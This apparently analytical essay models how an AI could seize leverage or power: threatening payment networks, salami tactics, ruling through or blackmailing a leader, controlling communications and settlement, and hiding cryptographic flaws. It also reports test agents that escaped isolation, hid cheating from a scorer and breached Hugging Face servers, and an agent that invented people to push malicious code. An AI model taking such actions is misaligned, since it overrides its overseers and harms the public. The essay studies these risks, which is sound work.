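If people were certain that the AI would stop payments, they would comply, since they would lose 10 by complying and 30 if payments stopped. But once they have refused, the AI loses 40 if it stops payments and nothing if it doesn't, so it will back down. People who understand this won't believe the threat and will refuse, even though they would lose three times as much if the AI carried it out as they would by complying.

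In practice people may not be sure what the AI would do. Let q be the probability, in their judgement, that it will stop payments if they refuse, and r the probability that it will stop them even if they comply. As before, D is what complying costs them and C is what they lose if payments stop. They should comply only if

D ≤ (q − r) × C

With D at 10 and C at 30, q has to exceed r by at least 1/3. An AI could succeed with a threat that people thought only 50% likely to be real, if they trusted it to keep its word afterwards. But an AI that was certain to carry out its threat would fail if people thought it 70% likely to stop payments anyway.

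Fear of further demands has a similar effect. If people expect to face the same demand four times, they will lose 40 by giving in each time. They would lose at most 30 by refusing once, if that ended the AI's control of the network.

Schelling observes that a threat can work however much it would hurt the threatener, as long as the other side believes it. In Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, a bomb-maker walks freely around London because he carries explosives in his coat, keeps his hand on the detonator, and the police believe he would use it. An AI might try something similar by programming the network to shut down at a deadline and giving up its ability to stop the shutdown. But people would want to check that it had really given up control, and letting them inspect the program might show them how to disable it. The bomb-maker also wanted only to be left alone, which is an easier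 kind of demand.

### Stopping part of the system

An AI could make its threat more believable by doing less damage. Schelling notes that landlords turn off the water and electricity and wait for tenants to leave, and rarely drag them out. When French troops refused in June 1945 to leave an Italian province that de Gaulle wanted to annex, President Truman stopped sending supplies to the French army, which depended on them. The pressure worked without a battle between allies.

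Suppose the AI stops card payments in shops but keeps paying power companies, chip makers and repair firms. People now lose 3 a week and the AI loses 0.5. If there is a one-in-five chance each week that people will give in, a week of disruption is worth 2 to the AI on average, four times what it loses, so it has a reason to continue. Stopping everything would still be a mistake, even if people were certain to give in, because the AI would lose 40 to win a demand worth 10. On these figures, people should comply if a substitute would take them more than about three weeks to build, because by then they would have lost as much as they would by complying.

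Selective disruption has drawbacks for the AI. It does less harm per week than broad disruption, so it supports only modest demands unless people need a long time to find a substitute. Companies whose accounts still work could make payments for those whose accounts don't. Sparing the power companies keeps the AI from disrupting its own electricity supply, but people could still cut off power to its computers.

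*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) describes a game in which people choose whether to trust an AI or shut it down, and the AI chooses whether to cooperate or fight. The paper concludes that the only stable outcome is for people to try to shut the AI down and for the AI to fight, provided that two conditions hold. The AI must gain at least as much by fighting people who trust it as by cooperating with them, and it must prefer fighting to being shut down. The second condition seems likely to hold. The game leaves out demands that people could meet, but it captures one danger of making them. Once an AI has begun to disrupt payments, people have learned that trusting it was a mistake, so they have more reason to shut it down.

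People's threats have to be believable too. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI that can either trade with people or steal from them. People punish theft only if punishing it harms them less than tolerating it. If they would have to close the payment network to punish the AI, the AI could steal quite a lot without being punished.

An AI could also gain control in small steps, which Schelling calls salami tactics. In his example, a child who has been told not to go in the water puts his feet in, then stands up, then starts wading, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. Similarly, an AI might ask for one extra permission at a time, none of them important enough to justify closing the network. This seems a more plausible way to go from operating a system to controlling it than making a single large threat, and the AI might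 never have to threaten anyone.

### What an AI would still want from people

Thompson also considers an AI so strong that people can neither punish it nor escape it. Such an AI could take everything at once, but people would then have little reason to go on producing. It might do better to tax them. Let S be what it gets by taking everything, s what it can take in each later period from people who have mostly stopped producing, and T what it gets from taxes each period. Let δ be the value it puts on a unit next period compared with a unit today. It chooses taxes if

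δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, δ must be at least two-thirds. Thompson expects an AI to be that patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan.

Even if the AI has only one chance to steal, people may be able to get it to pay for what they produce. They can make just enough for themselves until it pays in advance for more, since it can't steal what they haven't made. That would amount to a strike by all of humanity. Thompson's model treats humanity as a single player, so it leaves out the problem of getting everyone to join. It also assumes that the AI can already overpower every government. The model therefore describes how an AI might rule more than how it could come to power.

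The AI's need for people is one of the main quantities in a bargaining model by Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. Mohseni uses θ for the fraction of full productivity that an AI would keep if it stopped giving people enough to sustain their work. At zero it depends on them completely, and at one it doesn't need them at all. Some division of resources can leave both an uncaring AI and people better off than they would be without each other only if

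θ < 1 − m

Here m is the share of resources that people need either to keep working or to be as well off as they were before AI, whichever is larger. If m is 40%, such a division exists as long as the AI would lose more than 40% of its productivity without people. Even then, people may not get it, because bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if talks failed, and an AI that could harm them might leave them with less than they had before it existed.

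In the payment example, the AI would lose 40 by carrying out its threat because it depends on people. If it became more independent, it would lose less and its threat would be easier to believe, but it would also need less from people. Threatening to stop shared systems is therefore least effective for an AI that depends heavily on people, even though such an AI has the most reason to want their obedience.

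### How small groups have taken over states

Coups are probably the best historical evidence that a small group can rule a country after seizing only a few places in it. Edward Luttwak's *Coup d'État*, a manual on how to stage one, draws on more than 300 attempts in 70 countries since 1945, according to a 1969 notice in Kirkus Reviews. Luttwak's account is close to the chokepoint view, because it treats a coup as a kind of battle in which the plotters need secrecy, speed and good intelligence to capture the points from which a government runs the country.

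The political scientist Naunihal Singh offers a different explanation in *Seizing Power* (2014). He assembled data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, about half of which failed, and spent hundreds of hours interviewing people who had been on either side of coups in Ghana. He concluded that a coup is a coordination game. Good Authority, a political science site, quotes him defining this as a situation where everyone has a reason to do what others are doing and so acts on beliefs about what they will do. Most of the officers he interviewed said their political opinions had little to do with the side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to avoid losing soldiers in a hopeless fight, which helps explain why coups are rarely bloody.

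According to this account, plotters seize radio stations to change what officers expect one another to do. They do better to announce on air that they have already won than to explain their grievances, which gains them little.

*Power Lies Trembling*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's 2025 review of the book, uses a threshold model to explain how such an announcement can make itself true. Suppose there are 100 officers. Ten will join the coup whatever happens, 40 will join once they believe that at least 30 have joined, and the other 50 will join once they believe that at least 50 have. Without a broadcast, the coup stops at ten. If a broadcast convinces everyone that 30 officers have joined, the 40 join, which brings the total to 50, and then the rest join too. This can work even if no officer believes the broadcast, as long as each thinks the others will.

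In one of Singh's cases in Ghana, Jerry Rawlings started a successful coup with fewer than a dozen armed soldiers. The government had broadcast warnings about him and begged people not to cooperate, which made it look weak. By contrast, the men who tried to seize power in Moscow in 1991 included most of the senior members of the Soviet government. They surrounded Boris Yeltsin in the Russian parliament, but his allies spread rumours that the coup was collapsing. The plotters hesitated to attack, and the coup failed.

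Singh's evidence doesn't rule out Luttwak's account. Mitchell Sutton's 2016 review of *Seizing Power* points out that the book's statistical support comes from only two patterns. Coups by senior officers succeed more often, and so do coups in countries where earlier ones succeeded. Singh thinks generals succeed more often because they are better at convincing others they will win, but they also command more troops. Ngo thinks Singh and Luttwak describe different parts of the same process. If the Soviet plotters had captured Yeltsin at the start, he would have had no chance to organise resistance.

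*#Reviewing Seizing Power*, in The Strategy Bridge, argues that controlling a broadcaster isn't enough to take power. In Ghana in 1967, plotters controlled the news and discouraged senior officers from resisting, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested the plotters.

### Who would obey an AI?

The leaders of a successful coup take over a working state. Rawlings's soldiers didn't have to produce Ghana's electricity or collect its taxes, because other people already did and kept doing so under the new government. This is strong evidence that rulers don't have to produce most of what a society needs, and only need the people who do to keep working.

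But people who attempt coups usually belong to the existing state's elite, an advantage that an AI would lack. Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled another widely used dataset, count an attempt as a coup only if members of that elite are behind it. *Coups and Regimes*, which uses their data, reports 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. Because these were attempts by insiders, their success rate is weak evidence about an outsider's chances. Even insiders rarely try, with an average of about one attempt per country every 25 years.

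Officers also have to be able to imagine the plotters in charge. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, criticises Singh for giving this too little weight. Seven of Singh's eight case studies are from Ghana, and his data begin in 1950, which excludes two failed coups that Orbach has studied. In one of them, in July 1944, German officers tried to kill Hitler and seize power. They told their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow anyone else while Hitler lived. Once the radio announced that he had survived, even some of the conspirators' supporters deserted them.

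In February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo. Some senior officers sympathised, and for a few hours undecided ones seemed to be leaning towards the rebels. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt and said he would lead the Imperial Guard himself if the generals didn't act. After that, no one with influence could support the rebels.

Civilians can also affect whether a coup succeeds. In Turkey in 2016, plotters seized a major television station and used it to announce their coup, much as Singh would have advised. President Erdoğan appealed to the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup.

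An AI that openly claimed to rule would face all these difficulties. Hated dictators survive when everyone expects everyone else to obey, so unpopularity alone would not prevent an AI from ruling. But it would first have to create that expectation, and few officers would believe their colleagues were about to take orders from a machine.

They would also have more reason to resist than the officers in Ghana. In Singh's account, those officers could give in to a rival because both sides belonged to the same country and neither wanted to ruin it. Officers who feared that an AI would get rid of them once it no longer needed them might fight on even when they expected to lose. In the payment game, r would be too high. Open rule therefore looks unlikely while soldiers and officials are human. If machines did most of their work, the AI would depend much less on anyone's acceptance.

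Ruling through a human leader would solve much of this problem. A country's officials already obey its president, so an AI that controlled the president would not have to persuade them. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* argues that the leaders of the United States and China already hold so much power that anyone else seeking power would naturally try to persuade or subvert them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an AI that still needed human labour could gain power by secretly influencing leaders and paying people to do things for it.

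Threatening one leader would also be much easier than threatening a whole society. Releasing a president's secrets would not cut off the AI's electricity, so he would have good reason to believe that the AI might release them. But like anyone being blackmailed, he could not be sure that giving in would end the threats. An AI might do better to make itself useful to him than to threaten him.

The rebels in Tokyo also hoped to rule through someone else. They accepted the emperor's authority as divine and wanted only to replace his advisers with themselves and their supporters. One decision by the emperor defeated them, because the army obeyed him and not the men who claimed to act for him. A president who turned against an AI adviser would have the same advantage, at least if he could still reach his generals without going through the AI. Leaders also lose elections and die, and the AI would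 then have to win over their successors.

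## Control of communications and payment systems

A president who no longer trusted his AI adviser could act against it only if his orders still reached other people, and they might not if the AI also controlled the telephone network. Similarly, an order to freeze an AI's money has to pass through the computers that keep the accounts, and an AI that controlled those computers might block it.

Communications carriers are the cables, satellites and cloud services that move and store messages. An AI that controlled a carrier could cut people off from one another. If it only supplied the content of messages, it would have to influence people by persuading them.

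### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is probably the clearest case of one person holding a chokepoint in communications. Reuters (2025) cited an estimate that Starlink would earn about $9.8 billion in 2025, less than a hundredth of 1% of world output. Yet SpaceX operated about two-thirds of all active satellites, and an analyst at the consultancy behind the estimate said no existing system could replace Starlink.

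Ukraine's army used Starlink to talk to its troops, fly drones and aim artillery. In late September 2022, according to three people familiar with the order, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage around Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Staff switched off at least a hundred terminals. Drones watching Russian forces lost their connection, and a Ukrainian military official said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. SpaceX called this account inaccurate but didn't say what was wrong with it.

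The people who described the order thought Musk feared that a Ukrainian advance would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons. If they are right, a businessman interrupted an offensive because he disagreed with it, and the Ukrainian government couldn't stop him. But the effect didn't last. One Ukrainian specialist remembered the outage lasting several hours and another several days, and Ukraine later retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson.

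Musk had much less success in getting Ukraine to do what he wanted. On 3 October, a few days after the cut-off, he publicly suggested that people in the regions Russia had annexed should vote on whether to remain part of Ukraine. President Zelensky was angry, and Ukraine held no such vote. Musk had not made Starlink's service depend on it, so the episode doesn't show whether such a threat would have worked. Ukrainian officials worked hard to charm him afterwards, but with praise and medals, which were easy for Ukraine to give. PBS reports that Zelensky gave him a state honour, the Order of Freedom, and wants him to allow Starlink over Russian territory so that long-range drones can stay connected.

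Russian units had been using Starlink terminals although, as Kitachayev (2026) notes in The Moscow Times, nobody had officially supplied the service to Russia. On 5 February 2026 SpaceX cut them off by blocking terminals that weren't registered in Ukraine. Four days later, Russia had begun mass deliveries of terminals that used its own satellites, according to a Ukrainian defence adviser cited in OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026).

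These substitutes were apparently not as good. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reports that Ukraine retook more than 200 square kilometres in the first five days, although observers disagree about how much of that land Russia had held. In the last two weeks of February, Ukraine took more territory than it lost for the first time since 2023. Still, 200 square kilometres is well under 1% of the Ukrainian land that Russia occupied, and Russia went on fighting.

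Both times, the service's owner cut it off. An AI that operated Starlink for SpaceX would answer to Musk, who could tell his engineers to lock it out. It would control the network only if it could stop them, perhaps by changing the codes that the satellites require to accept a command. The engineers couldn't switch off the satellites by hand, so they might have to shut down the ground stations, which would cut off service for everyone.

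A fault in SpaceX's internal software stopped Starlink around the world for several hours in July 2025, so whoever controlled that software could probably stop it deliberately. When Musk ordered Starlink service cut in 2022, he needed his staff to carry out the order. Some Starlink employees were shocked, but the staff complied. An AI that had taken over their jobs could cut service without their cooperation.

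### Cables, cloud services and the November outages

Hundreds of undersea cables, with many different owners, carry nearly all the data that crosses the oceans, and operators can usually reroute data when one breaks. Cloud services are more concentrated, since four American companies hold most of the market, and a large customer may need months to move to a rival. Software already does much of the minute-to-minute work on both, such as routing data or restarting a failed server, because people would be too slow. Much of this software is ordinary automation that cannot plan or make demands.

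A run of failures in November 2026 gives some idea of what happens when communications and payment systems stop. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the main failures.

- Microsoft's email and other workplace tools failed around the world on 11 November. The company blamed a server upgrade and a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer.
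- On 13 November a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network kept American flights on the ground for more than four hours, the longest nationwide stop in 25 years.
- A software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed payments on 16 November, both for its own customers and for people sending them money.
- The next day, a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down during maintenance, and an internal update interrupted several Apple services.

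The government and the companies found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said AI agents had not caused its outage. A later version of the article by Grantham-Philips and colleagues adds that hackers breached an unclassified CIA system that month.

AI played an indirect part in the NSA's outage. It had recently helped to find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites worldwide, and organisations were hurrying to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on the rush to install them. So AI can already contribute to a shutdown without access to the system that fails.

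These outages probably understate how long an AI could keep a service down, because nobody was trying to prevent the repairs. An AI that controlled a network could hide the fault or damage the backups. It could also pass off sabotage as a bad update, and people might believe it after a month like that one. But it couldn't gain leverage that way, because leverage requires making a demand, and once the AI makes one, the network's owners know to look for an intruder rather than a bug.

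### Changing people's minds

Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. A company can quickly change its chatbot's instructions or withdraw it, and users can turn to other chatbots, newspapers or friends, so no single chatbot is a chokepoint. An AI might still influence many people before anyone noticed.

The best evidence that AI can win arguments comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows the average change in people's ratings compared with that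 group.

| Human persuader | Change, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its average reply was 294 words and arrived almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more checkable claims changed people's views more, whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

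In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that needed lasting public support would therefore have to keep talking to people.

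The experiments tested open arguments in conversations people had agreed to have. A chatbot with its own political aims might instead slip its arguments into ordinary conversations, but this seems to work much less well. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment that divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used the unmodified chatbot, then had one conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

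Eight weeks of covert persuasion changed people's views by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. (The 21-point figure isn't comparable to the 12.9 points above, which come from a 0–100 scale.) Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open debate.

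A shift of one percentage point could still decide a close election. If every voter used the same AI and it moved 1% of them from one party to the other, the gap between the parties would change by two points. The real effect would probably be smaller, since people may hold on to a party more firmly than to a view on one economic policy, and they don't all use the same chatbot. Trying to sway voters this way would also leave millions of transcripts for the developer to search.

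I would be wrong to infer from this that a president is safe from a covert adviser.

The experiment followed ordinary users, who may seldom have mentioned the policy. A leader who asks an AI for advice on the same decision every day gives it far more opportunities to influence that decision, and neither experiment tested this situation.

Open persuasion is more powerful, but people have to be willing to listen, and the evidence conflicts on whether a warning puts them off. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that the AI intended to persuade them weakened its effect on all 60 British policy issues tested. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a similar warning made no detectable difference when an AI argued against conspiracy theories. Perhaps warnings matter less when the facts mostly support one side. Neither study warned people that the AI had aims hostile to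 theirs, and such a warning would presumably put off many more of them.

Results like these have yet to show up in politics. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in studies, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible success, and finds no evidence of this. It may be too early to expect such evidence, since CBS News reports in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that American campaigns are still experimenting with AI text messages and only sometimes use them to persuade.

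An AI that controlled a telecommunications carrier might not need to persuade anyone, because it could withhold a president's order to his generals or send them a false one in his name. The president and generals could guard against this by meeting in person or agreeing on code words beforehand, but only if they already suspected the network.

### How a payment moves

When a customer of one bank pays a customer of another, the payment usually goes through three stages.

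| Stage | What happens | Who can halt it |
|---|---|---|
| Messaging | The payer's bank tells the other bank whom to pay and how much | Either bank, or the network that carries the message, such as SWIFT |
| Clearing | A clearing house works out what the banks owe one another | The clearing house |
| Settlement | The banks pay what they owe, usually from accounts at the central bank | The central bank |

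Suppose the first bank's customers send $100 million to the second bank's customers in one day, and the second bank's customers send $90 million back. The clearing house can offset the two sums, so only $10 million has to move at settlement.

Messaging is the easiest stage to replace, because banks can send instructions another way, though much more slowly. Settlement is the hardest, because the central bank keeps the accounts that all the other banks use. An AI that controlled settlement, including the backups, would come closest to the AI in the 2% world.

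Today's AI is mostly peripheral to this process. Banks and asset managers increasingly use it for credit scoring, fraud detection and managing investments, according to European Central Bank research described in EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). An AI agent that buys a plane ticket with its user's card has no more control over the payment system than any other customer. An AI that trades shares could lose a lot of money or help to cause a crash, but an exchange can suspend trading without stopping the payment of wages and bills.

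Fraud detection is closer to being a chokepoint, since software that can block suspicious payments could block every payment. But a bank could probably switch the software off within hours and accept higher fraud losses until it had a replacement, so the AI's leverage would be small.

The bank would have more trouble if many banks relied on the same supplier. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors risks that could spread across borders, listed criticality, concentration and substitutability among the vulnerabilities that authorities should watch as finance adopts AI (FSB, 2025). These are close to the three parts of the definition of a chokepoint. Only a few companies supply the specialised hardware, cloud computing and pre-trained models behind generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *FSB and BIS Warn Financial Authorities About Potential Risks of AI*.

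Authorities don't know exactly how much banks depend on outside suppliers. The FSB report says this reliance is particularly hard to monitor because data are limited and AI systems keep changing. European Central Bank researchers found that banks can share a risk even when they use the same technology for different tasks. If one bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection run on the same model, a fault in that model, or its pursuit of its own aims, could affect both.

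By August 2026, FSB chair Andrew Bailey had told G20 finance ministers that cyber risk from the most advanced AI was the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*). He asked banks and technology companies to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once through shared technology.

For now, reliance on a few AI suppliers gives leverage mainly to those companies. Their models would gain it only by escaping the companies' control, and even then they could halt credit decisions and fraud checks well before they could halt settlement.

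### Holding money and moving it

An AI could become rich without controlling any part of the payment system. It might earn money through a company registered by a human accomplice, then spend that money on renting computers and hiring people. But money in a bank is an entry in the bank's records, and a court or government can order the bank to freeze it. Western governments froze reserves belonging to Russia's central bank in 2022, and they would very likely do the same to an AI's few billion dollars once they knew whose money it was.

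Cryptocurrency is harder to freeze than a bank balance, because no bank keeps the records. The authorities can still order exchanges not to convert it into dollars, and an AI that wanted to buy electricity with it would need to find a company willing to risk accepting it. Wealth therefore gives an AI influence mostly while nobody knows that the AI owns it.

An AI that ran a payment system could ignore an order to freeze its own account. It could also stop one company's payments while letting everyone else's through, and this kind of selective pressure has the least downside for the AI. It would see who was paying whom, and might learn that the government had started to fund a replacement.

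An AI that controlled payment systems could not simply make itself rich. If it credited its own account with a trillion dollars, the banks' records would no longer agree, and banks compare their records regularly. It also could not force anyone to accept the money. A power company that knew where the money came from could refuse to sell it electricity, and the government could void the entries and restore an earlier copy of the accounts, if somebody had kept one out of the AI's reach.

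## Control of computer networks and weapons

Payment systems, telephone networks, power grids and many weapons run on computers, so an AI good enough at breaking into computers might gain control of all of them without anyone putting it in charge. The owners can usually remove an intruder. Weapons matter partly because an intruder that controls them might be able to stop the owners from removing it.

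### Access without consent

China could restrict rare earths because the refineries were on its own territory, and Musk could cut off Starlink because his company owned it. An AI that breaks into a network needs nobody's permission. It can also reach many organisations at once, because thousands may use a program with the same flaw, but it loses that access to each one when that organisation repairs the flaw.

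An intruder is also easier to notice when it has entered many networks. Suppose an AI has entered 20 power companies, and each has an independent 10% chance of noticing in any given week. The chance that it goes unnoticed for a week is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, compared with 90% if it had entered only one company. The first company to notice can also warn the other 19.

At present, AI's main effect on network security is to find flaws quickly, for both defenders and attackers. The maintainers of the core of Linux, the operating system on most internet servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI (Martin,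 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). All of these attacks exploited kinds of weakness defenders already knew about.

If an AI breaks into a network, either the network's owner or the company that runs the AI can normally cut it off. Developers can also limit what their models do for customers. OpenAI at first planned to let only trusted testers use the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). But nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent downloadable models were about as good at hacking as the leading closed models of four to seven months earlier.

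Depending on the network, an AI that broke in might steal money, read private messages or stop machines. It might also use the computers to run more copies of itself, which Karnofsky thought a single escaped AI could do. A company with good backups could replace most of what it lost, but it would first have to make sure the intruder wasn't in the backups too.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into a real company without being asked to. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a code called a flag. OpenAI meant most of the agents to work alone and without internet access. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of the tasks were impossible. Stuck agents found a way to leave one another messages on a shared system, which they also used to reach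 the internet.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 7 to 13 July. In that time, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. They hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

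The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached some private data. An attacker who could alter what Hugging Face distributes might reach many of its users, but Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it shipped, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026).

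OpenAI was running the agents and could have stopped them at any time, but it didn't because it hadn't understood what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. One of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the managers handling a security problem in early July did not realise how much the agents were communicating. The managers' repairs happened to wipe the board, and by 8 July the agents had built another. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI then began stopping the test runs, and later locked away the model mainly responsible.

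By then the attack on Hugging Face had largely died down. Many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. So for eleven days OpenAI could have shut the agents down but did not really control them. Agents with a more destructive aim could have done a lot of damage in that time.

The episode also bears on an assumption shared by the output and chokepoint views, that AI systems can plan and act together. Hundreds of agents that OpenAI had tried to keep apart divided up a complicated job. While it was active, one agent handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their runs, so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked. Their coordination was far from perfect, since some agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause.

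But the agents made no demands and showed little interest in power. Greenblatt (2026) adds in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they rarely seemed to want to deceive people, although many tried to hide their cheating from the automatic scorer. Greenblatt investigated with Cotra and another METR staff member. They had six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts, and they warn that this AI was often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from what they published.

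Like OpenAI's models, models from Google, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. In 10 of 122 runs of one test, AISI found that an agent had acted against real people or organisations without permission. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a free software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, which may have protected many systems, because code in such projects often ends up in many other programs.

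### Weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography keeps messages secret and lets a computer check who sent an order or a software update. An AI that could defeat those checks might pass off its own orders as the owner's without having to find a separate flaw in every network.

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which rest on different mathematics. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that two days earlier the NCSC had confirmed that a discovery it had learned of from the United States was new and valid,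 and that it concerned algorithms in use.

This went beyond what AI had done in the summer. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on two other methods, neither of which affected any system in use.

These weaknesses are in the mathematics, so owners have to replace the algorithm everywhere they use it, whereas a company can usually repair a faulty program with an update. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected the replacement to take several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. Equipment that is hard to update, such as old machinery in a power station, may take longer.

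The companies could warn governments because their researchers knew about the weaknesses. An AI with aims of its own would have a reason to keep them secret. It could then enter many systems through weaknesses their owners didn't know to fix, though exploiting them too freely would reveal them.

### From entering a network to holding a power grid

To control a power grid, an intruder must first get into a power company's office network and cross from there to the computers that operate the equipment. It must then learn what each device does and get past the safety systems. Finally, it must keep the company's engineers from taking back control.

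AISI tests the earlier stages on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not finish the attack because the model got stuck in the office network before reaching the industrial part. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version also finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company in 6 of 10 attempts.

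Those attacks were easier than real ones because AISI had already given the models access to the networks, which nobody was defending. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that in December two models solved AISI's hardest range, in which nobody had planted a flaw. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*, one model broke into this hardened network on every run. The first stages of an attack therefore no longer seem to be much of a barrier.

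Attackers who take over a computer network may not be able to keep control of the equipment it runs. In December 2015, hackers took over the controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Engineers drove to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, and most people had electricity again within about six hours.

A company that had got rid of its manual switches, or of the people who knew how to use them, would take longer to recover. An intruder might also cause a very long blackout by wrecking equipment, since a large transformer can take more than a year to replace. But the AI could not offer to undo the damage in return for a concession.

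Controlling a power grid for weeks against its owners' will would require keeping engineers away from hundreds of substations. Skill with computers isn't enough to do that unless the computers control something that can physically stop people.

Attacks on infrastructure are still likely. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that warning from the NCSC and names China as probably the best equipped to carry out such an attack. The warning concerns governments using AI as a tool. It suggests that disruption will become easier, but it is much weaker evidence about whether an AI could keep control of the systems it had entered.

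### Four kinds of military system

Armed forces use AI for very different jobs, and an AI that controlled one of them would not control the rest.

| System | What AI does now | Who can cut it off | What could replace it | What control would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target selection | Sorts intelligence and proposes targets | Commanders | Human analysts, much more slowly | Influence over what an army attacks |
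| Command software | Combines reports and helps to plan operations | The forces' own network staff | Radio, paper and messengers | The ability to blind or mislead an army |
| Autonomous vehicles | Steers, and guides some drones on to a target | Operators, while they have a working link | Vehicles with crews, and soldiers | Force that needs no soldier's consent |
| Nuclear command | Little that governments have made public | Political leaders and officers | Reserve command posts and separate links | A threat of enormous harm |

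Command software is the closest of the four to the communications networks that an AI might use to isolate a president. An army that lost it could still fight, but more slowly and with a poorer idea of where its own units were. Feeding an army false information through the software might be more useful to an AI than disabling it, because officers who know their system has failed will stop relying on it.

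### Maven and the war with Iran
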